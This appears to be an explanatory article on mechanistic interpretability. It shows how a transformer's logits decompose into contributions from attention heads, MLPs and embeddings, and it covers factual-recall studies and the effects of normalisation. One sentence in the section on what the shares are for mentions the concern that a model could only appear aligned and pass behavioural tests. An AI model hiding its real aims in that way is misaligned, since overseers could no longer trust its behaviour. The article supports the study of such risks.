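# Writing a transformer's output as a sum of contributions from its components

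## How does a transformer turn text into a prediction?

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes a piece of text and gives a probability to every word, or fragment of a word, that could come next. To do this, it uses a long series of modules that each add a list of numbers to one running total, and it computes the final scores from that total. We can therefore ask how much each module contributed to a score, such as how much of a model's preference for "Paris" over "Rome" came from one module in layer 20. This question is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what a trained network computes. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, compared the work to turning a compiled program back into readable source code, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from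 their paper.

### The residual stream

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. For each token, the model looks up a vector of $d$ numbers in a table called the embedding matrix. *An introduction to graphical tensor notation for mechanistic interpretability* (2024) diagrams the full architecture of GPT-2, where $d$ is 768; in large models, $d$ can be in the tens of thousands. Older models also add a vector that encodes the token's position in the text. Most modern models encode position later, inside the attention calculation, so the starting vector depends only on the token (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

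Take the prompt "The Eiffel Tower stands in the city of" and follow its last token. The token's embedding, $x_0$, is the first entry in what Elhage and colleagues named the residual stream: the running vector at one token position. The stream passes through $L$ layers. Each layer holds an attention module and then an MLP module (for multi-layer perceptron), and each module adds its output to the stream:

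$$x'_\ell = x_{\ell-1} + a_\ell, \qquad a_\ell = \mathrm{Attn}_\ell\big(N(x_{\ell-1})\big)$$

$$x_\ell = x'_\ell + m_\ell, \qquad m_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}_\ell\big(N(x'_\ell)\big)$$

Here $a_\ell$ is what the attention module in layer $\ell$ adds to the stream, $m_\ell$ is what the MLP adds, and $N$ is a normalisation step. (The attention module also takes in the streams at earlier positions, which the shorthand leaves out.) Many papers drop $N$ from these equations for brevity, but it matters for any exact accounting. Each module receives a normalised copy of the stream. The stream itself is not normalised, and the module can change it only by addition, so whatever a module adds stays in the stream unless a later one adds its negative.

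*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) uses "component" for anything that adds its output to the stream. A component can be a whole attention or MLP layer, a single head or neuron inside one, or, for convenience, the embedding. Some models, such as Pythia-1B, run a layer's attention and MLP modules in parallel on the same input instead of one after the other, but the outputs still add up in the same way.

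### What the two kinds of module do

Only attention modules move information from one token position to another. Each module consists of several heads that work in parallel, with 12 per layer in GPT-2. At position $i$, each head does the following.

1. It multiplies the normalised stream at $i$ by a learned matrix to get a query vector, and the normalised stream at every position $j$ up to and including $i$ by a second matrix to get key vectors.
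2. It takes the dot product of the query with each key and divides by the square root of the head's dimension. A softmax (the formula comes below) turns these scores into positive weights $A_{ij}$ that add up to one.
3. It multiplies the normalised stream at each position $j$ by a third matrix, $W_V$, to get a value vector $v_j$, and forms the weighted sum $\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$.
4. It multiplies the result, which in GPT-2 has only 64 entries, by an output matrix $W_O$ that brings it back to $d$ entries, and adds that to the stream at $i$.

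The attention weights determine which positions the information comes from, and $W_V$ and $W_O$ determine what information the head moves. In the Eiffel Tower prompt, a head with a large weight on "Tower" could move information about the landmark to the last position, where the model has to name a city. In the standard description, the model concatenates the heads' results and multiplies them by one large matrix. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that this is equivalent to multiplying each head's result by its own slice of that matrix and adding the products, which is why we can speak of a single head's output.

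An MLP module works on each position separately. Leaving out constant bias terms, it computes

$$m = W_{\text{out}}\,\sigma\big(W_{\text{in}}\,N(x')\big).$$

The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ maps the normalised stream to a longer list of numbers, typically four times as long as the stream. The nonlinear function $\sigma$ acts on each number separately, and $W_{\text{out}}$ maps the list back to $d$ entries. The numbers in the long list are the activations of the layer's neurons. Many current models, including Llama 3, use a gated version with one more matrix. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes attention as mainly routing and combining information across positions, and MLPs as often transforming that information and retrieving facts.

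### Normalisation

Without some control on the size of the vectors, deep networks are hard to train. Transformers use one of two formulas for $N$. LayerNorm, the older, subtracts the mean of the vector's entries and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x-\mu}{s} + b, \qquad \mu = \frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d (x_i-\mu)^2 + \epsilon}$$

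RMSNorm leaves out the subtraction and the shift $b$, and divides by the root mean square:

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = g \odot \frac{x}{s}, \qquad s = \sqrt{\frac1d\sum_{i=1}^d x_i^2}$$

In both, $g$ is a learned gain with one number per entry, and $\odot$ means entry-by-entry multiplication. The constant $\epsilon$, about $10^{-5}$, prevents division by zero, and $s$ is the normalisation scale.

Zhang and Sennrich proposed the second formula in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019). They hypothesised that LayerNorm's benefit comes from rescaling, not re-centring. In their experiments on translation and other tasks, RMSNorm performed about as well as LayerNorm and cut running time by 7 to 64 per cent. The two divisions give the same result when the entries of $x$ average zero. Llama, Mistral and Qwen all use RMSNorm, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

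Doubling every entry of $x$ also doubles $s$, so the normalised vector stays the same (apart from the effect of $\epsilon$). A module's input therefore depends on the direction of the stream, not its length. Because $s$ comes from the whole stream, a large addition by one module shrinks everything else in the normalised copy.

### Logits and probabilities

After the last layer the model normalises the stream once more and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, which holds one vector $u_w$ for each token $w$ in the vocabulary. The result is one score per token, the logit $z_w$. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities:

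$$z_w = u_w \cdot N(x_L), \qquad p_w = \frac{e^{z_w}}{\sum_v e^{z_v}}$$

To generate text, the model draws a token from these probabilities, appends it to the prompt and starts again.

A toy model shows the whole path in numbers that a reader can check by hand. Its stream has two entries, it has one layer with one attention head, it uses RMSNorm with a gain of 1, and its vocabulary holds only "Paris", "Rome" and "the". At the last position of the prompt, suppose that the stream develops like this:

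| Step | Symbol | Vector | Scale $s$ | Normalised copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | $x_0$ | (1, 7) | 5 | (0.2, 1.4) |
| Attention head adds | $a_1$ | (4, −2) | | |
| Stream after attention | $x'_1$ | (5, 5) | 5 | (1, 1) |
| MLP adds | $m_1$ | (2, −4) | | |
| Final stream | $x_1$ | (7, 1) | 5 | (1.4, 0.2) |

Let the unembedding vectors be (1, 1) for "Paris", (0, 1) for "Rome" and (−1, 0) for "the". The logits are then 1.6, 0.2 and −1.4, which give probabilities of about 77, 19 and 4 per cent.

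Now add 10 to all three logits. Each exponential in the softmax grows by the same factor, $e^{10}$, the factor cancels, and the probabilities do not move. A logit on its own therefore has no meaningful zero point, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, note, and a component that raises every logit equally has done nothing to the prediction. What carries information is the gap between two logits:

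$$z_w - z_v = \log p_w - \log p_v$$

In the toy model, the logit for "Paris" is 1.4 higher than the logit for "Rome", which makes "Paris" $e^{1.4}$, or about four, times as likely. Researchers either work with such a logit difference or centre the logits by subtracting the average over the whole vocabulary from each. The choice of second token affects what a logit difference helps explain. Comparing "Paris" with "Rome" helps explain how the model picked the city, while comparing it with "the", where the difference is 3.0, helps explain more about why the model produced a city's name at all.

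### Models with a different stream

Some recent models don't simply add up their layers' outputs. Kimi announced in 2026 that its K3 model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, uses Attention Residuals. According to *Depth Memory* (2026), this means that each layer's input is a weighted sum of the embedding and all earlier layers' outputs, with softmax weights that differ from layer to layer, whereas the standard design gives every earlier output the same weight. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) instead describes widening the residual stream into several parallel streams, which learned matrices mix from layer to layer. *Ablate and Rescue* (2026) warns that most interpretability techniques assume a single stream and don't carry over directly to models with several. Most published results are still based on the standard design.

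### Testing a component by changing it

Anyone with access to a model can read a component's output vector, but researchers intervene to find out what would have happened without it. In ablation, they replace the component's output with zero, its average, or its output on unrelated text, and measure how the prediction changes. In activation patching, they copy an internal activation from one run of the model into a run on a different prompt. Ferrando and colleagues give an example in which copying an MLP output from one prompt to another changes the answer from "Italy" to "France".

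*The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two effects of altering a component, using terms from the statistics of causation. The total effect is the change in the model's output when all later components recompute their outputs in response. The direct effect is the change when the later components keep their original outputs, so that only the altered component's own term in the final stream differs.

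To measure the direct effect of the toy model's attention head, we subtract its output, (4, −2), from the final stream and leave the MLP's output, (2, −4), unchanged. McGrath and colleagues also hold the final normalisation scale at its original value, which is 5 here. To measure the total effect, we run the MLP again on the embedding (1, 7) instead of (5, 5) and use its new output. A component at an earlier token position has no direct effect on this prediction, because its output can reach the last position only through a later attention head.

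### What the shares are for

Barez and colleagues worry that behavioural tests alone can miss a model that only appears to be aligned with its developers' aims, and Elhage and colleagues hoped that reverse engineering would explain known safety problems and reveal new ones. The size of the models makes both goals difficult. GPT-3 has 96 layers, each with an MLP and many heads. Finding the important components by ablation takes a separate run for each one, while splitting the logits into shares takes a single run and a matrix multiplication. If the shares can be trusted, a researcher studying why the model predicted "Paris" can start with the few components that contributed most of its lead over "Rome". Rushing and Nanda write that, "ideally", a component with a large direct effect was likely important for the prediction.

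## Is the output exactly a sum of what the modules write?

The final residual stream is exactly a sum, because the modules can change the stream only by adding to it. The logits are also a sum if we hold the final normalisation scale fixed, a step the next section examines. Only experiments on trained models can show whether the terms of the sum match separate steps in a model's reasoning.

### The residual sum

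The identity follows from the two update rules given earlier. In the last layer, $x_L = x'_L + m_L$ and $x'_L = x_{L-1} + a_L$, so

$$x_L = x_{L-1} + a_L + m_L.$$

We can replace $x_{L-1}$ in the same way, then $x_{L-2}$, and so on down to the embedding:

$$x_L = x_0 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} a_\ell + \sum_{\ell=1}^{L} m_\ell$$

Every vector here belongs to the same token position, usually the last one. Apart from rounding in the computer's arithmetic, nothing is approximate.

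The attention terms split further, by head and then by the position that each head attends to. Because multiplying by a matrix distributes over addition, we can move the head's output matrix inside the weighted sum over positions:

$$a_\ell = \sum_h W_O^h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, v^h_j = \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\, W_O^h v^h_j$$

Each term on the right is the vector that position $j$ supplied to position $i$ through head $h$. In the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers of 12 heads, the final residual stream is the sum of 144 head outputs, 12 MLP outputs and the embedding. On a ten-token prompt, splitting each head's output by source position turns the 144 head terms into 1,440.

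Researchers usually call this a split by source token, although "source position" would be more accurate. The value vector $v_j$ comes from the stream at position $j$, and after the first layer that stream can hold information from any earlier token, so a contribution from "Tower" may carry information from "Eiffel".

The equations above leave out the bias terms. An MLP's output bias is a constant vector that the layer adds at every position. The attention module's output bias is also constant, and it belongs to the layer as a whole rather than to any one head. A bias on the value vectors also adds a constant, because the attention weights sum to one, so head $h$ adds $W_O^h b_V^h$ no matter where it attends. We can collect all of these constants into one extra term. Biases on the queries, on the keys and inside the MLP come before a nonlinear step, so they affect what a module adds but have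 no term of their own.

Elhage and colleagues left biases out of their equations because any model can be rewritten without them by adding an entry to the residual stream that always equals one. Contributions computed from a real model must include the biases, or they will not add up to the logit. Comparing their sum with the logit is an easy way to check the code.

### Direct logit attribution

If we ignore the final normalisation, the logit of token $w$ is $u_w \cdot x_L$. Because the dot product distributes over addition, each component $c$ contributes $u_w \cdot c$ to the logit, and $(u_w - u_v) \cdot c$ to the logit difference between $w$ and $v$. Computing these contributions is called direct logit attribution. Multiplying a component by the unembedding matrix gives its contribution to the logit of every token in the vocabulary. For a real model with RMSNorm, *Logit Prisms* (Nguyễn,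 2024) uses $P = W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)/s$ as the multiplier, treating the scale $s$ as a constant.

This example uses a one-layer model without normalisation. Its embedding, attention head and MLP add the vectors below, and two tokens, A and B, have unembedding vectors (1, 1) and (1, 0).

| Component | Output | Share of A's logit | Share of B's logit | Share of A minus B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
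| Attention head | (2, 1) | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| MLP | (−1, 3) | 2 | −1 | 3 |
| Final stream | (2, 4) | 6 | 2 | 4 |

The logit difference is 4, which makes A about 55 times as likely as B. The embedding raises both logits by 1, so it doesn't affect A's lead. The head adds the most to A's logit and would look like the most important component if we considered only that logit, but it adds most of that amount to B as well. The MLP adds less to A but also lowers B, so it accounts for three quarters of the lead.

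Suppose the head attends to two positions, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, and the value vectors there become (2, 2) and (2, −2) after multiplication by $W_O$. The first position contributes (1.5, 1.5) and the second (0.5, −0.5), which add up to the head's (2, 1). Their shares of the logit difference are 1.5 and −0.5, so the head's share of 1 is the net result of the first position favouring A and the second favouring B.

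Nguyễn applied the same steps to gemma-2b, a small model from Google, on the prompt "The capital city of France is". Among the later layers, layer 15's attention output stood out for favouring "Paris" over eight other capitals by a wide margin. Nguyễn split that output by head and source position and traced much of the advantage to head 6 and the token "France".

### An exact sum of nonlinear terms

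The identity sums the outputs that the modules computed in one run of the model. It does not give a formula for those outputs. In the example above, the MLP received the stream after attention, (3, 1). If the head had added nothing, the MLP would have received (1, 0) and might have produced something quite different from (−1, 3). We therefore cannot subtract the head's share of 1 from the total of 4 and conclude that the model without the head would have a logit difference of 3.

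Wendler (2024), in *Direct logit attribution*, puts this in one line. If a head adds $a$ to the stream, and $R(a)$ stands for everything that the later modules add after receiving it, then

$$\text{logits} = W_U\,a + W_U\,R(a).$$

Direct logit attribution measures the first part. The second part depends on $a$ through all the nonlinear steps that follow, and also includes what later modules would have added anyway. A separate section covers the difference between a component's direct and total effects.

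In a model with a single attention layer and no MLPs, nearly all of the nonlinearity is in the attention weights. Elhage and colleagues proposed a thought experiment of running such a model once to record the attention weights, then running it again with the weights fixed at those values. The logits in the second run are a linear function of the input tokens. Fixing the nonlinear parts in this way also lets a researcher trace a contribution back through earlier layers. Nguyễn did this for the "Paris" contribution and found that most of it came from the initial embedding of "France". The matrix that mapped the embedding of "France" to the logit of "Paris" also mapped the embeddings of other countries to the logits of their capitals. This is evidence about the model, because the algebra alone gives no reason to expect the matrix to work for other countries, such as Vietnam.

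Without evidence of this kind, the split is only arithmetic, because any vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways. For example, the MLP's (−1, 3) is also (5, 5) plus (−6, −2), which would give shares of 5 and −2 in the logit difference, and these also add up to 3. Modules are at least real parts of the program, but two of them may do one job together. In gemma-2b, the embedding has a large positive share of the logits and the first attention layer has an equally large negative one. Nguyễn suggests that this is because the model uses the same vectors for embedding and unembedding, so each input token strongly predicts itself and the next module has to cancel that. Read separately, the two shares look like major influences on the prediction. Elhage and colleagues also saw hints that some heads and neurons erase information that earlier layers wrote, which would produce more pairs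 like this.

### Factual recall as a sum

The most detailed case for meaningful terms comes from Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2023), in *Summing Up The Facts*. They studied how models complete prompts such as "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", and concluded that the models do it additively. By this they mean more than the identity, which holds for every transformer. Their definition has three conditions:

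1. Several components directly and independently raise the logit of the correct answer, measured against the average over the vocabulary.
2. The components differ in kind, so that they raise and lower different sets of tokens.
3. Their contributions add up on the correct answer, even if it is not the top token of any one component.

The second condition excludes a model that just gains confidence from two copies of the same component. Their example compares two ways to decide whether a number is divisible by 6. A model could memorise the multiples of 6. Or one circuit could add 1 to the logit of "true" for even numbers, a second could add 1 for multiples of 3, and the logit of "false" could be a constant 1.5. The "true" logit then reaches 2, and exceeds 1.5, only for multiples of 6. The second method is additive, and neither circuit could do the task alone.

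Most of the experiments used Pythia-2.8b, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters. The data were 106 handwritten prompts covering 10 relations, such as "plays the sport of" and "has the capital city of". Chughtai and colleagues kept only prompts where the correct answer's logit was among the model's ten highest, and it was usually the highest. For each prompt they also listed wrong answers that fit the subject but not the question, such as "Rome" for the Colosseum's country, and wrong answers that fit the question but not the subject, such as "Spain". They could tell what information a component was using by checking which wrong answers' logits it also raised.

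To sort the heads, they extended direct logit attribution to source tokens. They divided each head's share of the correct logit into the part that came from the subject tokens ("The Colosseum") and the part from the relation tokens ("is in the country of"). If one part was on average more than ten times the other, they named the head after the larger part. They called the other heads mixed. They found four kinds of contribution at the last position.

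**Subject heads** take facts about the subject from the subject's tokens, whatever the prompt asks for. One head raised "basketball" for Michael Jordan even when the prompt asked for a country. Another gave "Italy" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "India" for the Taj Mahal.

**Relation heads** attend to the question and raise many possible answers, such as a long list of countries or sports. They raise the correct answer little or no more than the others.

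**Mixed heads** contribute from both the subject tokens and the relation tokens. For the Colosseum, one such head added 0.96 to the logit of "Italy" from the subject tokens and 0.30 from the relation tokens, for a total of 1.26.

**MLP layers** at the last position also raise the scores of many answers of the right type without favouring the correct one. On a prompt about the Eiffel Tower's country, the tokens they raised most included the first parts of the names Niger, Burkina Faso and Estonia.

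Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the subject heads add 2 to the logits of both "Italy" and "Rome", while the relation heads and MLPs add 2 to those of both "Italy" and "Spain". "Italy" ends up with 4 and the others with 2, which makes it about seven times as likely as either. Neither group alone could have picked out "Italy". Chughtai and colleagues suggest that training leaves in the stray boosts to "Rome" and "Spain" because the softmax turns a moderate gap in logits into a large gap in probability. Such boosts are visible in the model's top three tokens, which were "Italy", "Albania" and "Rome" for the Colosseum, and "France", "Belgium" and "Paris" for the Eiffel Tower.

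Some individual heads rank the right answer first on some prompts. The mixed head in the Colosseum example had "Italy" as its top token, and its top token for the Taj Mahal was "India". But another mixed head ranked "Rome" above "Italy" for the Colosseum, and its top token for the Taj Mahal was "Paris". A model that relied on any one of these heads would often be wrong.

### How strong are the numbers?

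Chughtai and colleagues took the ten heads with the largest shares on each prompt and classified 37 per cent as subject heads, 33 per cent as relation heads and 30 per cent as mixed. Subject heads supplied 18 per cent of the correct answer's logit, relation heads 24 per cent, mixed heads 27 per cent and MLPs 30 per cent. When calculating these logit shares, Chughtai and colleagues left out several components that lower the correct logit, so the shares describe only the contributions that raise it.

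They also removed each group's direct contribution to the logits and measured the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the correct answer. These are four of the eight relations that they report:

| Relation | Loss before | Without subject heads | Without relation heads | Without mixed heads | Without MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| plays the sport of | 0.68 | +17% | +254% | +346% | +483% |
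| is in the country of | 0.51 | +250% | +710% | +375% | +207% |
| has the capital city of | 1.41 | +67% | +206% | +91% | +223% |
| has the primary macronutrient of | 1.60 | +191% | +11% | +69% | +189% |

A 710 per cent increase lowers the typical probability of the correct country from about 60 per cent to under 2 per cent. Removing any of the four groups made the predictions worse for every relation, though the subject heads barely mattered for sports and the relation heads barely mattered for nutrients.

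This test is weaker evidence for additivity than it looks. It measures only direct effects, so the result follows almost arithmetically from the shares Chughtai and colleagues had already measured. They chose this test because models partly compensate when a researcher removes a component outright.

A patching experiment gives better evidence that the contributions are independent. Chughtai and colleagues copied the outputs of the top five relation heads from a prompt about one subject into a prompt about another. If those heads carried information about the subject, the predictions should have got worse. On average, the predictions about sports did not. For countries, the log-probability of the correct answer did not fall, but its lead over the other subject's answer shrank slightly.

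As with "Paris" and "Rome" earlier, the choice of second token affects what a researcher can find. If we tracked only the logit difference between "Italy" and "Spain", most of the relation heads' and MLPs' contributions would cancel out, and the subject heads would seem almost entirely responsible for the prediction. Chughtai and colleagues make this criticism of Wang and colleagues (2022), who studied how GPT-2 identifies which of two people a sentence refers to. Their analysis compared one name with the other, so it left out how the model determines that the next word should be a name.

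Chughtai and colleagues acknowledge that they studied mainly one model, on a small set of facts with short, categorical answers, and that the factor of ten separating the kinds of head is arbitrary. They also found all three kinds in GPT2-XL, GPT-J and Pythia-6.9b, where they checked two relations. But in Pythia-6.9b the kinds were less distinct. One relation head could pick out "basketball" for Michael Jordan and "soccer" for David Beckham while attending only to the relation tokens. When the researchers blocked attention from the relation tokens to the subject, the head raised the same sports for every player. Earlier heads had evidently copied facts about the player onto the word "sport", where the relation head read them. The researchers expect larger models to use more sophisticated circuits.

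They also doubt that a head is always the right unit. In a hypothetical example, two heads handle three tasks. The first head adds +1 to answer A, +2 to B and −2 to C, and the second adds +1 to A, −2 to B and +2 to C. When only the first is active the answer is B, and when only the second is active it is C. When both are active, B and C cancel and the pair adds +2 to A, but anyone who read the heads one at a time would see large contributions to B and C that have nothing to do with the result. Chughtai and colleagues began their project hoping to find real cases of this, but did not find the conditions for it in factual recall.

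### What later work adds

Other researchers have found the same pattern outside factual recall and have used the split by source token in practice. When Nguyễn gave gemma-2b the prompt "7+2=", one MLP layer strongly favoured "9", but none of its most active neurons clearly favoured "9" on its own. One separated odd digits from even ones, another lowered the score of 7, and the effects of others rose and fell in waves across the digits. Their sum peaked at 9. This result fits the third condition well, but it comes from a single prompt.

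Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, studied prompts where a user's instruction conflicts with the system's, such as "answer in French" against "answer in English". They used direct logit attribution by source token to find heads through which the user's instruction contributed more to the first output token than the system's did. In those heads, they scaled up the value vectors at the system's instruction and scaled down those at the user's. In one set of tests, this raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system's instruction from 7 to 84 per cent. The attributions guided an intervention that changed the model's behaviour over a whole answer, which we would not expect just from knowing that the contributions sum to the output.

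In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber (2026) give some evidence for the split by head. They trained linear classifiers to tell which of five relations a model was about to complete, such as "child" in a sentence about an actor and his son. In four Llama 3 and Qwen3 models, classifiers that used the heads' separate outputs were right 90 to 91 per cent of the time. Those that used the attention output as a whole were right 75 to 87 per cent of the time, so adding the heads together makes the relations harder to tell apart. Accuracy fell to about 65 per cent when the classifiers used only what the heads took from the first-mentioned entity, here the subject of the relation. But a classifier can use information that the model itself ignores, and Popovič and Färber point out that their attributions explain the classifier's decisions, not the model's.

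*Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) shows theoretically that adding the outputs of a subject head and a relation head can be enough to recall facts. It constructs a one-layer model without MLPs that does this in a simplified setting. One head handles the relation, and the other attends to the subject and filters out attributes that do not belong to it. The researchers chose the weights themselves, so the result shows what such a model can do but not what large models learn.

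The main challenge to the additive account comes from questions that cannot be answered by adding separate contributions from the subject and the relation. Italy is the only country strongly associated with the Colosseum, so "things about the Colosseum" plus "countries" is enough to identify it. The same method fails to separate "Mozart's mother is" from "Mozart's father is", because Maria and Leopold are both people strongly associated with Mozart, and a general list of mothers' names would be of little help. A position cannot receive information from later ones, so the stream at "Mozart's" is identical in both prompts and cannot indicate which parent is the answer. *Back Attention* (Yu, Belinkov and Ananiadou, 2025) examined 889 queries of this form in Llama2-7B and found that the correct name scored higher than the alternative only at the relation and the last position, in deeper layers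 that combine features of Mozart with the relation. The output is still a sum, but some of its terms already depend on subject and relation together, which is close to what Chughtai and colleagues saw in Pythia-6.9b.

Yu and colleagues also show that contributions can add up to a wrong answer. For two-step questions such as "Mozart's mother's spouse is", they compared the correct answer with two plausible wrong ones in 568 cases. The model favoured the correct answer in 52 per cent of cases and the intermediate person, here Maria, in 42 per cent. In the failures, late layers drew heavily on the position of "mother", where the stream already pointed to Maria. This raised the correct answer's logit, but raised Maria's more.

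Wang and Xu (2025), in *Functional Abstraction of Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, instead describe recall as a function that the relation defines and the model applies to the subject. In Llama2-7b and Mistral-7b, they swapped the activations at the subject or relation tokens between prompts, and they report that the answer changed to match. This experiment does not decide between their account and the additive one, in which the model sums separate contributions from the subject and the relation, because both predict that swapping the relation will change the answer.

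Even when a term clearly favours the right answer, its origin can be complicated. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers have to process the subject's tokens before a model can answer. They ran 2,000 prompts on each of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, keeping the subject's activations at some layers and replacing them at the others with those of a different subject. On average, a minimal route had about six steps in Llama and eight in Qwen, counting the embedding, and many routes skipped layers. For about 80 per cent of the facts, they found a second, deeper route that also worked, though they do not know whether the models use it without intervention. What these layers write at the subject's position reaches the last position only through later attention heads. A share such as the 0.96 that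 "Italy" received from the Colosseum's tokens therefore measures how much arrived but does not identify the layers that produced it.

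## How much does normalisation disturb the sum?

A real model normalises the final residual stream before it computes the logits, a step the example in the last section left out. Normalisation is linear except for the division by the normalisation scale $s$. If we divide every component's share by the scale that the model used in that run, the shares still add up exactly. But removing a component also changes the scale, and with it every other component's share, so a component's share can be a poor estimate of the effect of removing it. In GPT-2 Small, the average error of this estimate for attention heads is about half the size of the average effect.

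### Folding the linear parts into the weights

In LayerNorm, subtracting the mean is the same as multiplying by the fixed matrix $C = I - \frac1d \mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and applying the gain $g$ is the same as multiplying by a diagonal matrix. The logits are therefore

$$W_U\,\mathrm{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{1}{s}\,\big(W_U\,\mathrm{diag}(g)\,C\big)\,x + W_U\,b.$$

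We can multiply out the matrix in brackets once and use it as a new unembedding matrix. The last term, which comes from the shift $b$, is a constant for each token. We can do the same for the matrices that attention and MLP modules use to read the stream. Researchers call this folding, and it leaves the model's outputs unchanged. *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning* (Heimersheim, 2024) points out that after folding, the only step left in both LayerNorm and RMSNorm is dividing by $s$.

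We cannot fold the division into a fixed matrix, because $s$ depends on $x$. Doubling the length of the stream leaves the normalised output unchanged, but it would double the output of a fixed matrix.

### Freezing the scale

The usual remedy is to record $s$ during the run and treat it as a constant. If $v = u_w - u_v$ is the difference between two (folded) unembedding vectors, component $c$ contributes $v \cdot c / s$ to the logit difference. Many researchers freeze the scales inside the network in the same way to trace contributions back through earlier layers. He, Ge and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dictionary Learning Improves Patch-Free Circuit Discovery in Mechanistic Interpretability* for a small transformer that had learned to make legal moves in the board game Othello.

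If we add RMSNorm, with no learned gain, to the one-layer example, we divide the final stream (2, 4) by its scale, $\sqrt{(4+16)/2}$, or about 3.16. The lead of token A over token B shrinks from 4 to 1.26, and all three shares shrink by the same factor. The table compares these shares with the effect of removing each part from the final stream and recomputing the scale.

| Part removed | Frozen-scale share | Stream left | New scale | New logit difference | Direct effect |
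|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0 | (1, 4) | 2.92 | 1.37 | −0.11 |
| Attention head | 0.32 | (0, 3) | 2.12 | 1.41 | −0.15 |
| MLP | 0.95 | (3, 1) | 2.24 | 0.45 | 0.82 |
| Sum | 1.26 | | | | 0.56 |

The direct effect is the original logit difference minus the difference after the head is removed. If the scale were held fixed, as in McGrath and colleagues' version, it would equal the head's share. Here the head has a positive share, yet A's lead grows when we remove it, because the unnormalised lead falls by a quarter, from 4 to 3, while the scale falls by a third. The direct effects also no longer add up to the logit difference.

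Write $s_{-c}$ for the scale without component $c$. Then

$$\text{direct effect} = \frac{v \cdot c}{s} + v \cdot (r - c)\left(\frac{1}{s} - \frac{1}{s_{-c}}\right).$$

The first term is the frozen-scale share, and the second is the change in the other components' shares. For the head, they are 0.32 and −0.47. The embedding has no share in the difference, so its −0.11 comes entirely from the second term.

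If the component is small compared with the stream, and $z$ is the logit difference, this simplifies to

$$\text{direct effect} \approx \frac{v \cdot c}{s} - z\,\frac{c \cdot r}{r \cdot r}.$$

The fraction $c \cdot r / r \cdot r$ measures how much of the stream the component supplies along the stream's own direction. These fractions add up to one. In the example, the embedding supplies 10 per cent of the stream and none of A's lead, the head supplies 40 per cent of the stream and 25 per cent of the lead, and the MLP supplies 50 per cent of the stream and 75 per cent of the lead. The head's share of the stream is larger than its share of the lead, so on balance it reduces the lead.

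Splitting the model into smaller components doesn't reduce the error relative to the share, because halving $c$ halves both terms of the formula. The approximate effects (−0.13, −0.19 and 0.32 in the example) always sum to zero, because the shares and the corrections both add up to $z$. They must sum to zero, since scaling the whole stream doesn't change a normalised output.

The scale cannot change which of two tokens is ahead, because dividing by a positive number never changes a sign. Subtracting the head's share from the total leaves 0.95, so A would still be ahead of B without the head. In a model with RMSNorm, this test is exact for removals from the final stream. With LayerNorm, the constant from $b$ does not scale with the rest, so it could change which token is ahead when the gap is small. Normalisation therefore affects the model's confidence much more than which token ranks first.

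*Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) notes that the final rescaling varies from one generated token to the next, but is about the same for all heads at one token and so doesn't change their ranking. This is true when ranking by share, but ranking by direct effect can give a different order. In the example, the head has a larger share than the embedding but a lower direct effect.

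### Removing LayerNorm from GPT-2

Heimersheim asked whether a language model needs the division. In GPT-2 Small, the scale $s$ is similar for most tokens but much larger for the first token of a text and the markers that separate documents. This suggested replacing $s$ with a fixed average. Doing so in every layer at once destroyed the model, but Heimersheim could remove the divisions one at a time by training the model a little after each removal.

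Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, extended the method to all four sizes of GPT-2, from 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, in steps of about half a million tokens. They replaced the normalisation layer by layer, first in front of the MLPs, then for the inputs to the attention queries and keys, then for the inputs to the values, and replaced the final normalisation last. The loss jumped after many of the removals and then recovered. To keep training stable, they added a penalty that pushed the scale of the final stream towards the same value at every position.

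As a control, they gave copies of each model the same amount of training with LayerNorm left in. The table shows the average loss on OpenWebText and on the Pile, a more varied collection. They filtered out Pile texts containing tokens that never occur in OpenWebText.

| Model | Training steps | OpenWebText, with LayerNorm | OpenWebText, without | Filtered Pile, with LayerNorm | Filtered Pile, without |
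|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 300 | 3.013 | 3.080 | 2.811 | 2.876 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 500 | 2.739 | 2.764 | 2.572 | 2.635 |
| GPT-2 Large | 600 | 2.624 | 2.638 | 2.507 | 2.516 |
| GPT-2 XL | 800 | 2.480 | 2.505 | 2.382 | 2.399 |

The largest gap in the table, 0.067 for GPT-2 Small on OpenWebText, means the version without LayerNorm gives the correct token a typical probability about 6.5 per cent lower than the control model does. On the filtered Pile, the original models, without any extra training, did better than both versions, and their loss was 0.03 to 0.10 lower than that of the versions without LayerNorm. Longer training did not close the gap between the versions without LayerNorm and the control models.

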